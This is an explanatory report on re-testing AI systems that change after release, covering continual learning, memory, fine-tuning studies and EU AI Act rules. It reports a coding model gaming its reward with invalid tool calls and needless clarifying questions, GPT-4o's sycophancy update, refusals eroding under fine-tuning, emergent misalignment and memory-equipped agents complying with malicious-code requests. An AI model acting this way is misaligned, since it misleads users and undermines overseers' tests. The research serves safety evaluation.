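# Re-testing and re-certifying AI systems that change after release

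## What does it mean for an AI system to change after release?

Re-testing means taking an AI system that was evaluated before release and evaluating it again afterward. Re-certification means deciding again whether the system should have legal approval. Both are needed because an AI product, unlike a kettle, can change after it passes its tests. A product sold under the same name may give different answers to the same question a few months later.

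An AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The system also includes an interface, instructions given to the model before each conversation, notes stored from past conversations, and tools such as web search. A change to the model or any of these other parts can change what the user gets.

### Train, freeze, test, release

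Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, follow a standard sequence. They train a model on a huge body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then train it further with human or automated feedback so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Then they freeze the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that they no longer change. Testers examine the frozen copy, and the developer releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes this sequence as "train, freeze, evaluate, deploy" and points out that people tend to overlook the freezing step.

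The released model does not train during use, so a user who tells it that it made a mistake does not change its weights. The developer may collect such complaints, train a new version on them, test that version and release it.

This separation makes test results useful. Suppose a government institute tests a model M and writes a report. The report applies to the product on sale because the developer then sells M. If the product keeps learning after release, users get M′, then M″, and so on, and the report is still accurate about M but no longer describes the model people use.

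*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, uses *z* for the internal state of a system, meaning its weights plus any stored notes, earlier messages and settings that affect its answers. Given an input *x*, the system draws its output from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* keeps its starting value *z*₀, so a given question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. Testers sample from *p*(· | *z*₀, *x*), so once *z* changes, their results still apply only if someone can show that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour.

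If an AI system has changed since it was tested, even a good test was of a different system. A test of the same system can still be flawed, because testers may have chosen poor questions or the model may behave more cautiously when an input looks like a test.

### The kinds of change

The most familiar change is a new version, which the developer trains, tests and releases under a new label. OpenAI's GPT-4-0613 was one such version, and anyone could identify the model from its label.

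Scheduled retraining follows the same pattern on a shorter cycle, with new data from the site where the system is used. A factory that uses cameras to find faulty parts might retrain its inspection model every month as its products change. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a feature from the machine-vision company MVTec for adapting models to changing production in this way.

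A developer can also keep one set of weights for all users and update it based on what they do. Social media feeds, which adjust in real time to what people look at, are a rough precedent, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Wilf-Townsend's *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) notes that by late 2025, the company behind the coding tool Cursor was updating one of the tool's language models several times a day.

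A system can also change after release by having separate weights for each customer or user. *When Models Learn* (Tunguz, 2026) describes test-time training, a technique in which the weights change while the model works on a prompt, so the copy that has served one person differs from the copy that serves another.

An AI system's memory, instructions and tools can change while its weights stay the same. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT stores details about its users, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, takes notes on a user's preferences and feedback.

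Finally, a model can change through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. This is often done by a deployer, which the EU's AI Act defines as an organisation or person using an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. Google's Vertex AI platform, for example, lets business customers fine-tune Gemini models. If a developer has published a model's weights, others can build on them without its help. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, built a model on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, as Constantin reported in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (2026).

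| Change | Who causes it | Who can see it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | The developer | Everyone, if the developer announces and labels it | Yes, the developer can bring back the old version |
| Scheduled retraining | Whoever runs the retraining, often the developer or the operator of the system | That party; users seldom | Yes, if that party kept the earlier weights |
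| Shared weights updated from use | All users together, through a process the developer designed | The developer | In bulk, from a saved copy; a single lesson, hardly |
| Separate weights for one customer or user | That customer or user, often without meaning to | Whoever holds the copy | As for shared weights, but copy by copy |
| Memory, instructions, tools | The user, the deployer, the developer, or the system through its own note-taking | Anyone with access to the store or settings | Usually, by deleting the entry or removing the tool |
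| Fine-tuning by a deployer | The deployer | The deployer; the original developer if the work runs on its platform | Yes, by returning to the original model |

One product can go through several of these changes. Wilf-Townsend imagines a software company that retrains a general model for the insurance trade, and an insurance agent whose daily use then changes it further. By then, neither the original developer nor the software company has tested the version the agent is using.

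Only part of the table describes continual learning, which here means lasting change in a system's behaviour caused by its own use after release, whether the change is stored in weights or in memory. New versions and one-off fine-tuning are excluded because a person decides on the change and carries it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues make the same distinction. It matters for testing because continual learning does not itself provide the obvious moment to test again that a deliberate change does.

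### Why a note is easier to remove than a lesson in the weights

If a user tells an assistant with memory that she tests computer security for a living, the software saves this as a note in a database. When she starts another conversation, the software fetches the notes that look relevant and adds them to the context window, the text that the model reads before it answers. Someone can check what the system has stored by reading the database, and can end the note's influence by deleting it and any summary that repeats it.

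If the system learns in its weights instead, the conversation becomes training data. Training slightly changes a great many of the weights, and no single weight stores what was learned. The same weights also encode everything else the model can do, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests, so new learning can overwrite old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known of it for more than 35 years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights, whereas a harmful document can simply be deleted.

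By late 2026 that last claim needs some qualification. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, discusses experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out from the weights alone which games small networks could play, and made a language model with 0.8 billion weights better at mathematics by editing them directly. Goedecke is unimpressed because the small networks had labelled inputs and the language model had a specific fault, a tendency to get stuck in loops on long tasks. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) got further in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, in which a model repaired a damaged copy of itself, without reading the original weights, to more than 80% of the original accuracy on image tasks it had never seen. These edits raised scores, but neither piece of work shows that an editor can undo a bad lesson, which requires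 finding it, removing it and leaving the rest of the model as it was.

A developer that kept a copy of the earlier weights can always restore them, but doing so removes everything the system has learned since, useful as well as harmful. Some designs reduce this loss. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds a small set of trainable ones, which the developer can later remove. Google's Titans design confines learning during use to a small module beside a frozen core.

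So memory is the more manageable kind of change, but it is still change. If the security tester later asks for code that exploits a known flaw, the model reads her request together with a note that makes it look legitimate, and may comply where the tested copy, which had no notes, refused. The Oxford piece sets memory aside because the weights stay fixed, whereas Pacchiardi and colleagues count it as a form of continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues have the better argument on whether a test result still holds, because that depends on the whole state *z*, which includes the notes. Their evidence that stored memory causes harm is weaker. They point to current models that lose their safeguards within a single long conversation, and consider the same failure plausible, though not yet shown, for memory that lasts across conversations.

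Reading a stored note doesn't always reveal how it will affect a model's behavior. "Works in security" looks harmless in a database but may change how the model responds. A new tool may not leave any suspicious text to review. For example, a model that had no email access during testing gains new ways to do damage when a deployer connects it to a mailbox, even though its weights haven't changed.

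### How things stand in December 2026

Leading models still usually change through new versions from the developer. Pacchiardi and colleagues list memory features among the mechanisms "already in wide use" and changes to weights after release among those still being researched. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter issue from the summer of 2026, describes the same split in the market. Systems that store useful memories and revise their own instructions, often with a person approving each change, are spreading because the changes are cheap and easy to reverse. Routine updates to weights are rarer because a business first needs answers about privacy, poisoned data, forgetting and rollback.

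The newsletter counts more than 20 startups built around some form of learning from use. The count doesn't show how many of them update weights, because it includes companies that work only with memory or instructions. Company descriptions can be just as unclear. *The plural of intelligence*, the website of Noeri, a firm that raised $110 million in November 2026, advertises AIs that "keep learning from real work" for the one company that owns them. The site mentions better skills, tools and models, but a buyer could not tell from this how often the weights change.

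Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI lab had released a leading general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative agreed a month later. Some people expected this to change in 2026. Transformer quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year.

The later evidence shows no such product. In August, Tunguz, an investor, wrote that every model his readers had ever used froze on the day its training ended. His claim overlooks narrow products like Cursor's but fits the general-purpose ones. In September, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, still described continual learning as a problem the field might fail to solve, in a discussion that Patel published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*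 (2026). Fan and colleagues, who revised their paper on December 3, start from the premise that developers train a language model once and freeze it. On the public record, then, no leading general-purpose model updates its weights in everyday use. But developers disclose little about how often they update their models, and users cannot check from outside.

One problem with letting each person's use change a model's weights is cost. A provider can serve millions of people from one shared set of weights, but if each person's use changes them, it must run a separate copy for each person, which takes more chips. Another problem is forgetting, though experts disagree about how much it matters. Chan, in the February 2026 slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, considers it less of a problem now that models are large, while Transformer cites some evidence that larger models may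 forget more.

Neither obstacle looks permanent. In the main experiment by Fan and colleagues, an openly available model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own failures and rewrote the weights responsible for them. It became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen, and its accuracy kept rising over eight consecutive sessions. The method doesn't need the usual training machinery, only the computation that a company already runs to answer its users. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* also argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most researchers assume, if existing techniques scale up.

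### Three one-time judgements

Pre-release testing produces the broadest of the judgements that later changes can make out of date. The developer or a government institute runs benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scored answers) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), and the developer publishes results in a document called a model card or system card. Chan notes that these methods cost too much to repeat continually. One of the slides describes a hypothetical case in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That would make 720,000 new versions a day.

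Product certification is a legal judgement. The EU AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to show, through a conformity assessment, that a system meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The assessment covers the system as it is at that time and its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies.

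Developers set capability thresholds in their own safety policies. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as real help with making a biological weapon, at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy has one for AI that speeds up AI research. Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* on November 3 that the company expected it might cross this threshold imminently. A week later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on anything it had observed in current ones.

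A developer can look ahead like this for models it is building, but this is much harder for a copy that changes while someone else is using it. Wilf-Townsend raises the case of a model in a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory whose ordinary work slowly adds to its ability to help with a bioweapon. Such a model could be below the threshold at release and above it a year later, and the developer would find out only by measuring again.

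## How far can learning in use move a system from the version that was tested?

Changes after release can affect a system's abilities, such as how well it solves mathematics problems, or its behaviour, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime. Behaviour can change while ability stays the same. For example, a model that could write malicious software when it was released, but refused to, becomes more dangerous if it stops refusing. In the research so far, fairly small amounts of ordinary training or use have changed behaviour substantially, while gains in ability have been modest.

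Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. The coding tool Cursor is a well-documented exception.

### A coding model that changes every five hours

Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Its coding model, Composer, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Cursor's engineers train Composer with reinforcement learning, in which software gives the model's actions a score, called a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely.

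They first used live reactions to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward. Suppose a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

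0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Training therefore pushes the model to show nothing when users would accept fewer than one suggestion in four. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but the result was similar. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Composer's longer loop. The software on users' machines records how they respond to the current checkpoint, the saved version of the weights now in service. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards. It then calculates adjustments to all the weights, applies them and tests the result. If the tests show no significant regression, the new checkpoint goes live. One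 cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short because the training works best on reactions to the model's current behaviour.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. The model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor's post doesn't include sample sizes, margins of error, or the number of cycles the comparison covers.

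These average improvements are small, but Composer also learned two ways to game its reward through the same loop. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The model has to make a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally threw out training examples with invalid calls. Composer could therefore avoid the negative reward it would have received for an ordinary failure. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

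The other problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it never wrote could not lower its score. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is often the right thing to do, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer did it, and without a change the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

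Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users complain when the work doesn't get done. This is plausible for faults that annoy programmers, but less plausible for faults they don't see, such as a security hole in code that otherwise runs well. Models can also game the reward outside live training, as Cursor reported when it trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on synthetic tasks.

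The tests before each release include CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail. Its tasks come from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers, with a median of 181 changed lines of code per task, and it measures code quality, efficiency and how the model interacts with the user. A checkpoint that had become worse at programming would probably do badly on it. But CursorBench is the only test named in the post on real-time training, which doesn't mention any test of whether Composer still refuses harmful requests. According to the post, the tests are meant to ensure that a checkpoint is no worse than the previous one, but comparing each version with the previous one can let small losses add up.

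### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. Users liked this, at least at first. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model since May 2024. Part of the April update's training signal came from use, but it wasn't continual learning, because people at the company decided to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

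OpenAI trains each update with a mix of rewards, such as those for correct, helpful and safe answers. This time it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also made changes intended to improve the use of memory and bring in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

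The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test and liked it, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

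The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal that the new reward had trained the model to optimize.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

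*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a controlled comparison of three versions of a chat model. Two were trained to win "love" reactions from users, one moderately and one aggressively, and the third had no such reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The more weight the training gave to love reactions, the more of them the model received. But the aggressively trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The researchers found this problem by reading the responses, as it didn't show up in the count of love reactions.

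### Ordinary fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

The faults in these products were mostly in how they addressed users and how much work they did. The evidence that a model can stop refusing dangerous requests comes from laboratory experiments on fine-tuning. By 2024 researchers had found that harmless training data could have this effect, and newer work has measured how often it happens.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned copies of eight openly available chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They used five harmless datasets for the fine-tuning. Three contained general instructions and answers, one of them about programming, and the other two contained school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Most copies trained on only 1,600 examples. The researchers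 then sent each copy 288 harmful requests and had two AI models judge the answers.

In 84 of the 138 copies, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions caused most of the increases. With the most common method of fine-tuning, a dataset called Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 copies of the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, originally refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on Alpaca it began its answer with a plan for the robbery. When trained on mathematics instead, it still refused. Task data weakened refusals in only one of the eight models.

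Chance also affected the results. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times, with different random starting points. In 4 of 40 combinations, some copies crossed the 10-point line and others didn't. Someone who tests one fine-tuned copy therefore can't assume that another copy trained on the same data will behave the same way.

The researchers also checked whether the fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the internal activity of each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned copies. Applied to activity at the end of the user's request, the probe still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, even in a copy that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer began, however, copies with weakened refusals kept a median of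 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the other copies. A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Still, the result suggests that these models could recognize harm as well as before but refused less.

Task data isn't always safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same mathematics problems substantially weakened safety in two small models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which had kept its refusals in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. So the kind of data doesn't determine on its own whether a model stays safe, and details of the training or the safety test must matter too. *RefusalGuard* also proposes a fine-tuning method that protects the internal structure behind refusals. The method preserved much more of the models' safety and kept their mathematics scores competitive.

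### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour on subjects the training data did not cover. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and its answers to unrelated questions then included wishes to harm people and take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of fine-tuning itself. They asked the copies to complete 240 neutral sentences, one of which began with a friend's betrayal. The copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

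The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, whose misaligned answers rose by 13.4 percentage points on the sentence test and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. But only 2 of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two models each have more than 200 billion weights. The misbehaviour came late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have stopped training before it appeared and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, they would have kept 75% and 87%.

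This is encouraging for a company that fine-tunes a model once and can compare saved versions, but stopping early is harder to apply to a loop like Composer's, which has no planned end. However, the researchers chose the insecure code deliberately. A system that learns from use would have the same problem only if its users supplied enough similar material.

Other work gives reasons to distrust any single figure for emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the training data. Training on a few good examples seemed to realign the models almost immediately, but much of this apparent recovery came from differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points to evidence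 that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual test can count a general loss of ability as bad intent.

Mitigations can also make re-testing harder. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three mitigations that developers use in production. All three reduced the misbehaviour, but particular triggers, including harmless prompts, still brought some of it out. A tester who didn't use one of those triggers would conclude that the mitigation had worked.

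### Agents that change through memory and tools

An agent is a system that uses a model to carry out tasks in several steps, for example by browsing websites or running code. When people first raised the concern that lasting memory can weaken an agent's safeguards, there was little evidence for it, but two sets of experiments have since tested it directly.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through a standard set of software problems three times and stored summaries of the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the stored summaries and 54.4% with them. The share of requests it successfully carried out rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because it failed to fulfil many of the requests it no longer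 refused.

The memories in that experiment came from ordinary programming. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested harmless experience more widely, using seven models and three safety tests. Their agents stored routines from everyday web or household tasks and looked up the three most relevant ones at each step. In all 21 combinations of model and test, the agents carried out more harmful requests than before, with increases of about 2 to 14 percentage points.

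| What changed | Model | Harmful requests used in the test | Carried out before | Carried out after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored coding strategies | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Write malicious code | 0.6% | 20.6% | Shao and colleagues |
| Sequence of working steps | Qwen2.5-72B | Write malicious code | 54.4% | 83.1% | Shao and colleagues |
| Stored routines from web tasks | GPT-4o | Misuse a web browser | 37% | 50% | Zhao and colleagues |
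| Stored routines from web tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Misuse a web browser | 17% | 23% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Stored routines from household tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Do something dangerous at home | 24.5% | 36.4% | Zhao and colleagues |

To check whether longer prompts were distracting the model from its safety training, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In a version of the experiment where agents added memories as they worked, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks with its memories, up from 37% at the start. With the extra instructions it carried out 38%, so the content of the memories was responsible for the increase. The researchers think this is because agents learn from records of completed tasks how to get things done, but not when to refuse. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed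 fewer harmless tasks.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a single event. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Some time after round 50, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. A re-test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Each test used only ten questions, so the experiment shows that a sudden change can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

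The case in the second row of the table involves no memory. Software searched for the sequence of steps that solved the most programming problems, and selected one in which the agent makes three separate attempts and combines them into one answer. But when asked for malicious code, the agent tended to choose the most detailed attempt, which was often the most harmful.

Agents can also write their own tools. In 25 test cases, Shao and colleagues gave an agent a harmless task that might lead it to write a reusable tool, and then a similar task where security mattered. Averaged over eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the tool had a flaw or because they used a sound tool carelessly. This figure doesn't measure how far the agents moved from a tested version, because the researchers didn't compare them with agents that had no tools of their own.

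Simple precautions helped somewhat. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as reference material and make its own decisions, it refused 66.9% of the requests for malicious code, up from 54.4% but still far below the original 99.4%. Testers also have more benchmarks than they did in 2025. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several new ones for memory, including one for flattery that persists across conversations and one for harm that develops as memories accumulate.

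### How much ability changes

Systems that improve themselves could also outgrow their capability tests. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrote its own fine-tuning data. Ordinary training on that data then updated its weights. Fan and colleagues' 27-billion-weight model edited itself without that training step.

The researchers gave the model access to its weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a programming environment. It could run code to change the weights and could test itself a limited number of times. Before the model submitted an edit, the researchers' software checked it once on practice problems the model couldn't otherwise use. The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. The best of the three edits it submitted produced the 6.6-point gain mentioned earlier, from about 57% to 64% on 490 new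 problems.

The model probably didn't learn much new mathematics. Its main weakness was failing to finish answers, and any answer that ran past a length limit counted as wrong. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times. The best edit added 0.5 to one type of setting in many of the model's layers, and fewer answers then ran past the limit. Every session started from the original weights, and accuracy rose over the eight sessions because better edits replaced earlier ones. This leaves open whether a model could keep building on its own edits.

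Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit. The 4-billion model's edits left it unable to solve any problem in its own tests, and it withdrew them. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. A tester would notice damage like this at once. The successful edit is harder to re-test because the model still works and seems better. Fan and colleagues recommend that developers test every self-edited model for safety and that a person approve it before anyone uses it. The changes are easy to inspect because each edit is a short program that a person can read and undo.

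Adding knowledge is difficult in a different way, because a model that can recite a new fact may be unable to use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) followed invented facts through 20 to 100 later changes to a model's weights. When models trained on a bare statement of a fact, the gap between reciting and using it was 27.4 points. Training on varied restatements cut the gap to 5.4 points.

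The experiments on fine-tuning and memory show that abilities a model already had at release can become available to people it would once have refused. None of the experiments described here shows a system gaining a dangerous ability through everyday use, and the laboratory model that gradually becomes useful to a bioweapon maker is still hypothetical.

### Why products may differ from laboratory experiments

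Some updates leave safety intact. In 54 of the 138 copies that Cao and colleagues made, compliance with harmful requests rose by less than 10 points or not at all. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that a model keeps its safeguards under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where software can check the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. If so, much of the training that improves models at coding and mathematics would be fairly safe.

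Shao and colleagued found that safety declined in every model they tested that had trained on tasks it generated itself, including models trained only on coding problems. Some of these started as base models, which haven't yet been trained to be careful assistants, so their safety had less room to fall. A short round of safety training afterward raised one of them from 59.5% safe answers to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained on its own tasks.

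Laboratory experiments can exaggerate the risk in products. Most of the fine-tuning results come from small open models, and most of the agent results come from models from 2025. Researchers often let a change run without the checks that a company would make before release, and some write test cases to bring out a fault. A commercial product may also have filters that block the model's harmful answers.

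Laboratory experiments can also understate how far learning in use moves a system. Zhao and colleagues followed their agents for at most 800 steps and saw no sign of recovery. An agent in a busy company could take that many steps in a short time. The GPT-4o update also went through checks that laboratory experiments leave out. OpenAI ran standard tests, consulted experts and tried the model on real users, but still had to withdraw it within days.

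## When does EU law treat a changed AI system as a new product?

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so a coding assistant that retrains every five hours doesn't need a certificate, either at release or after it changes. Some high-risk systems are products that already need outside approval, such as certain medical devices, or perform a safety function in one. Others have a use on the Act's own list, which includes recruitment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. When a high-risk system changes after release, the law treats it as new if the change is a "substantial modification", an idea that EU lawmakers took from the rules for ordinary goods.

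### The rule for ordinary products

Before selling a product covered by EU safety law, a manufacturer must check it against that law, document the evidence and attach the CE marking. Afterwards people repair the product, upgrade it or put it to new uses, and at some point the old evidence no longer fits. Guidance on where that point lies is in the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a handbook that doesn't itself bind anyone. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, sets out the handbook's criteria. A changed product counts as new if:

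1. its original performance, purpose or type is different, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this;
2. the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has gone up;
3. someone makes the changed product available or, where the law covers this, puts it into service.

According to White & Case's *Revised EU “Blue Guide” on product rules zooms in on e-commerce*, all three conditions must hold, and the answer depends on the individual case.

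Suppose a workshop speeds up a second-hand metal press so much that the guard no longer stops it before a hand can reach the plates, and then sells the press. If the original risk assessment did not foresee the higher speed, the press is a new product, and the workshop must meet the duties of an original manufacturer. CMS's *2022 Blue Guide* lists the technical documentation, the EU declaration of conformity and the CE marking among these duties. Ordinary maintenance does not make a product new, even if a replacement part works better than the old one because technology has improved, as long as the product stays within the use and range of performance that its designers had in mind.

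The 2022 edition added a section on software. According to Cooley's *The new blue* (2022), it expects the manufacturer of a finished product to foresee the risks of the software inside it, including some cyber risks and the loss of an internet connection. The edition also applies a similar three-part test to software changes. CERRE adds that updates can count as maintenance as long as they don't affect compliance.

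### Five versions of the test

EU lawmakers have since written their own versions of the test into binding laws. The General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products, has applied since December 2024. The Machinery Regulation will apply from January 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital elements, such as routers and software.

| Text | Does an expected change escape the rule? | What must the change do to count? |
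|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide | Yes, if the initial risk assessment foresaw it | Alter performance, purpose or type, and also alter the hazard or raise the risk |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Yes, if the initial risk assessment foresaw it | Affect safety by altering the hazard, creating a new one or raising the risk |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, if the manufacturer foresaw or planned it | Create a hazard or raise a risk so that the machine needs certain new protective measures |
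| Cyber Resilience Act | The definition has no such exception | Affect compliance with the cybersecurity requirements, or alter the intended purpose |
| AI Act | Yes, if the initial conformity assessment foresaw or planned it | Affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alter the intended purpose |

The Machinery Regulation has the narrowest test. It treats a machine that has become more dangerous as new only if the added danger requires guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable and strong. The General Product Safety Regulation excludes changes that consumers make to their own products for their own use.

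Under the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, the main question is whether a change affects compliance, and neither definition requires the product to have become more dangerous. In practice, the gap between a test based on compliance and one based on risk is narrower. CERRE reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, providers should consider whether an update brings risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, for example by making a new kind of attack possible. Prighter's *Recital 39* reproduces examples from the law's preamble. A security fix that changes how a product works only to lower the risk is generally not a substantial modification, nor is a new interface language, but a feature that changes what the product was meant to do typically is.

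In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must copy the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, but the list of provisions to copy doesn't include the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification or its duty to reassess. So if a factory robot's software changes, the Machinery Regulation's narrower test will probably determine whether the robot counts as a new product, while the AI Act's test will apply to a changed recruitment tool.

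### The AI Act's definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines "substantial modification". The definition has several parts, most of which are open to interpretation.

The definition requires "a change to an AI system" rather than to a model, so a change can count even if the weights stay the same. CERRE suggests that guidance should cover changes to the model, tools and standing instructions, safeguards such as filters, and the way people supervise the system. The definition doesn't require the change to be deliberate.

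The change must come after the provider first supplies the system or after its first use. This timing can be hard to determine because providers often test a new version on some of their real users. CERRE points out that such a test could count as either research on the next version or use of a modified system. The Act exempts research before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, it allows such testing under separate rules that require a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved, so an A/B test like Cursor's would be much harder to run on job applicants.

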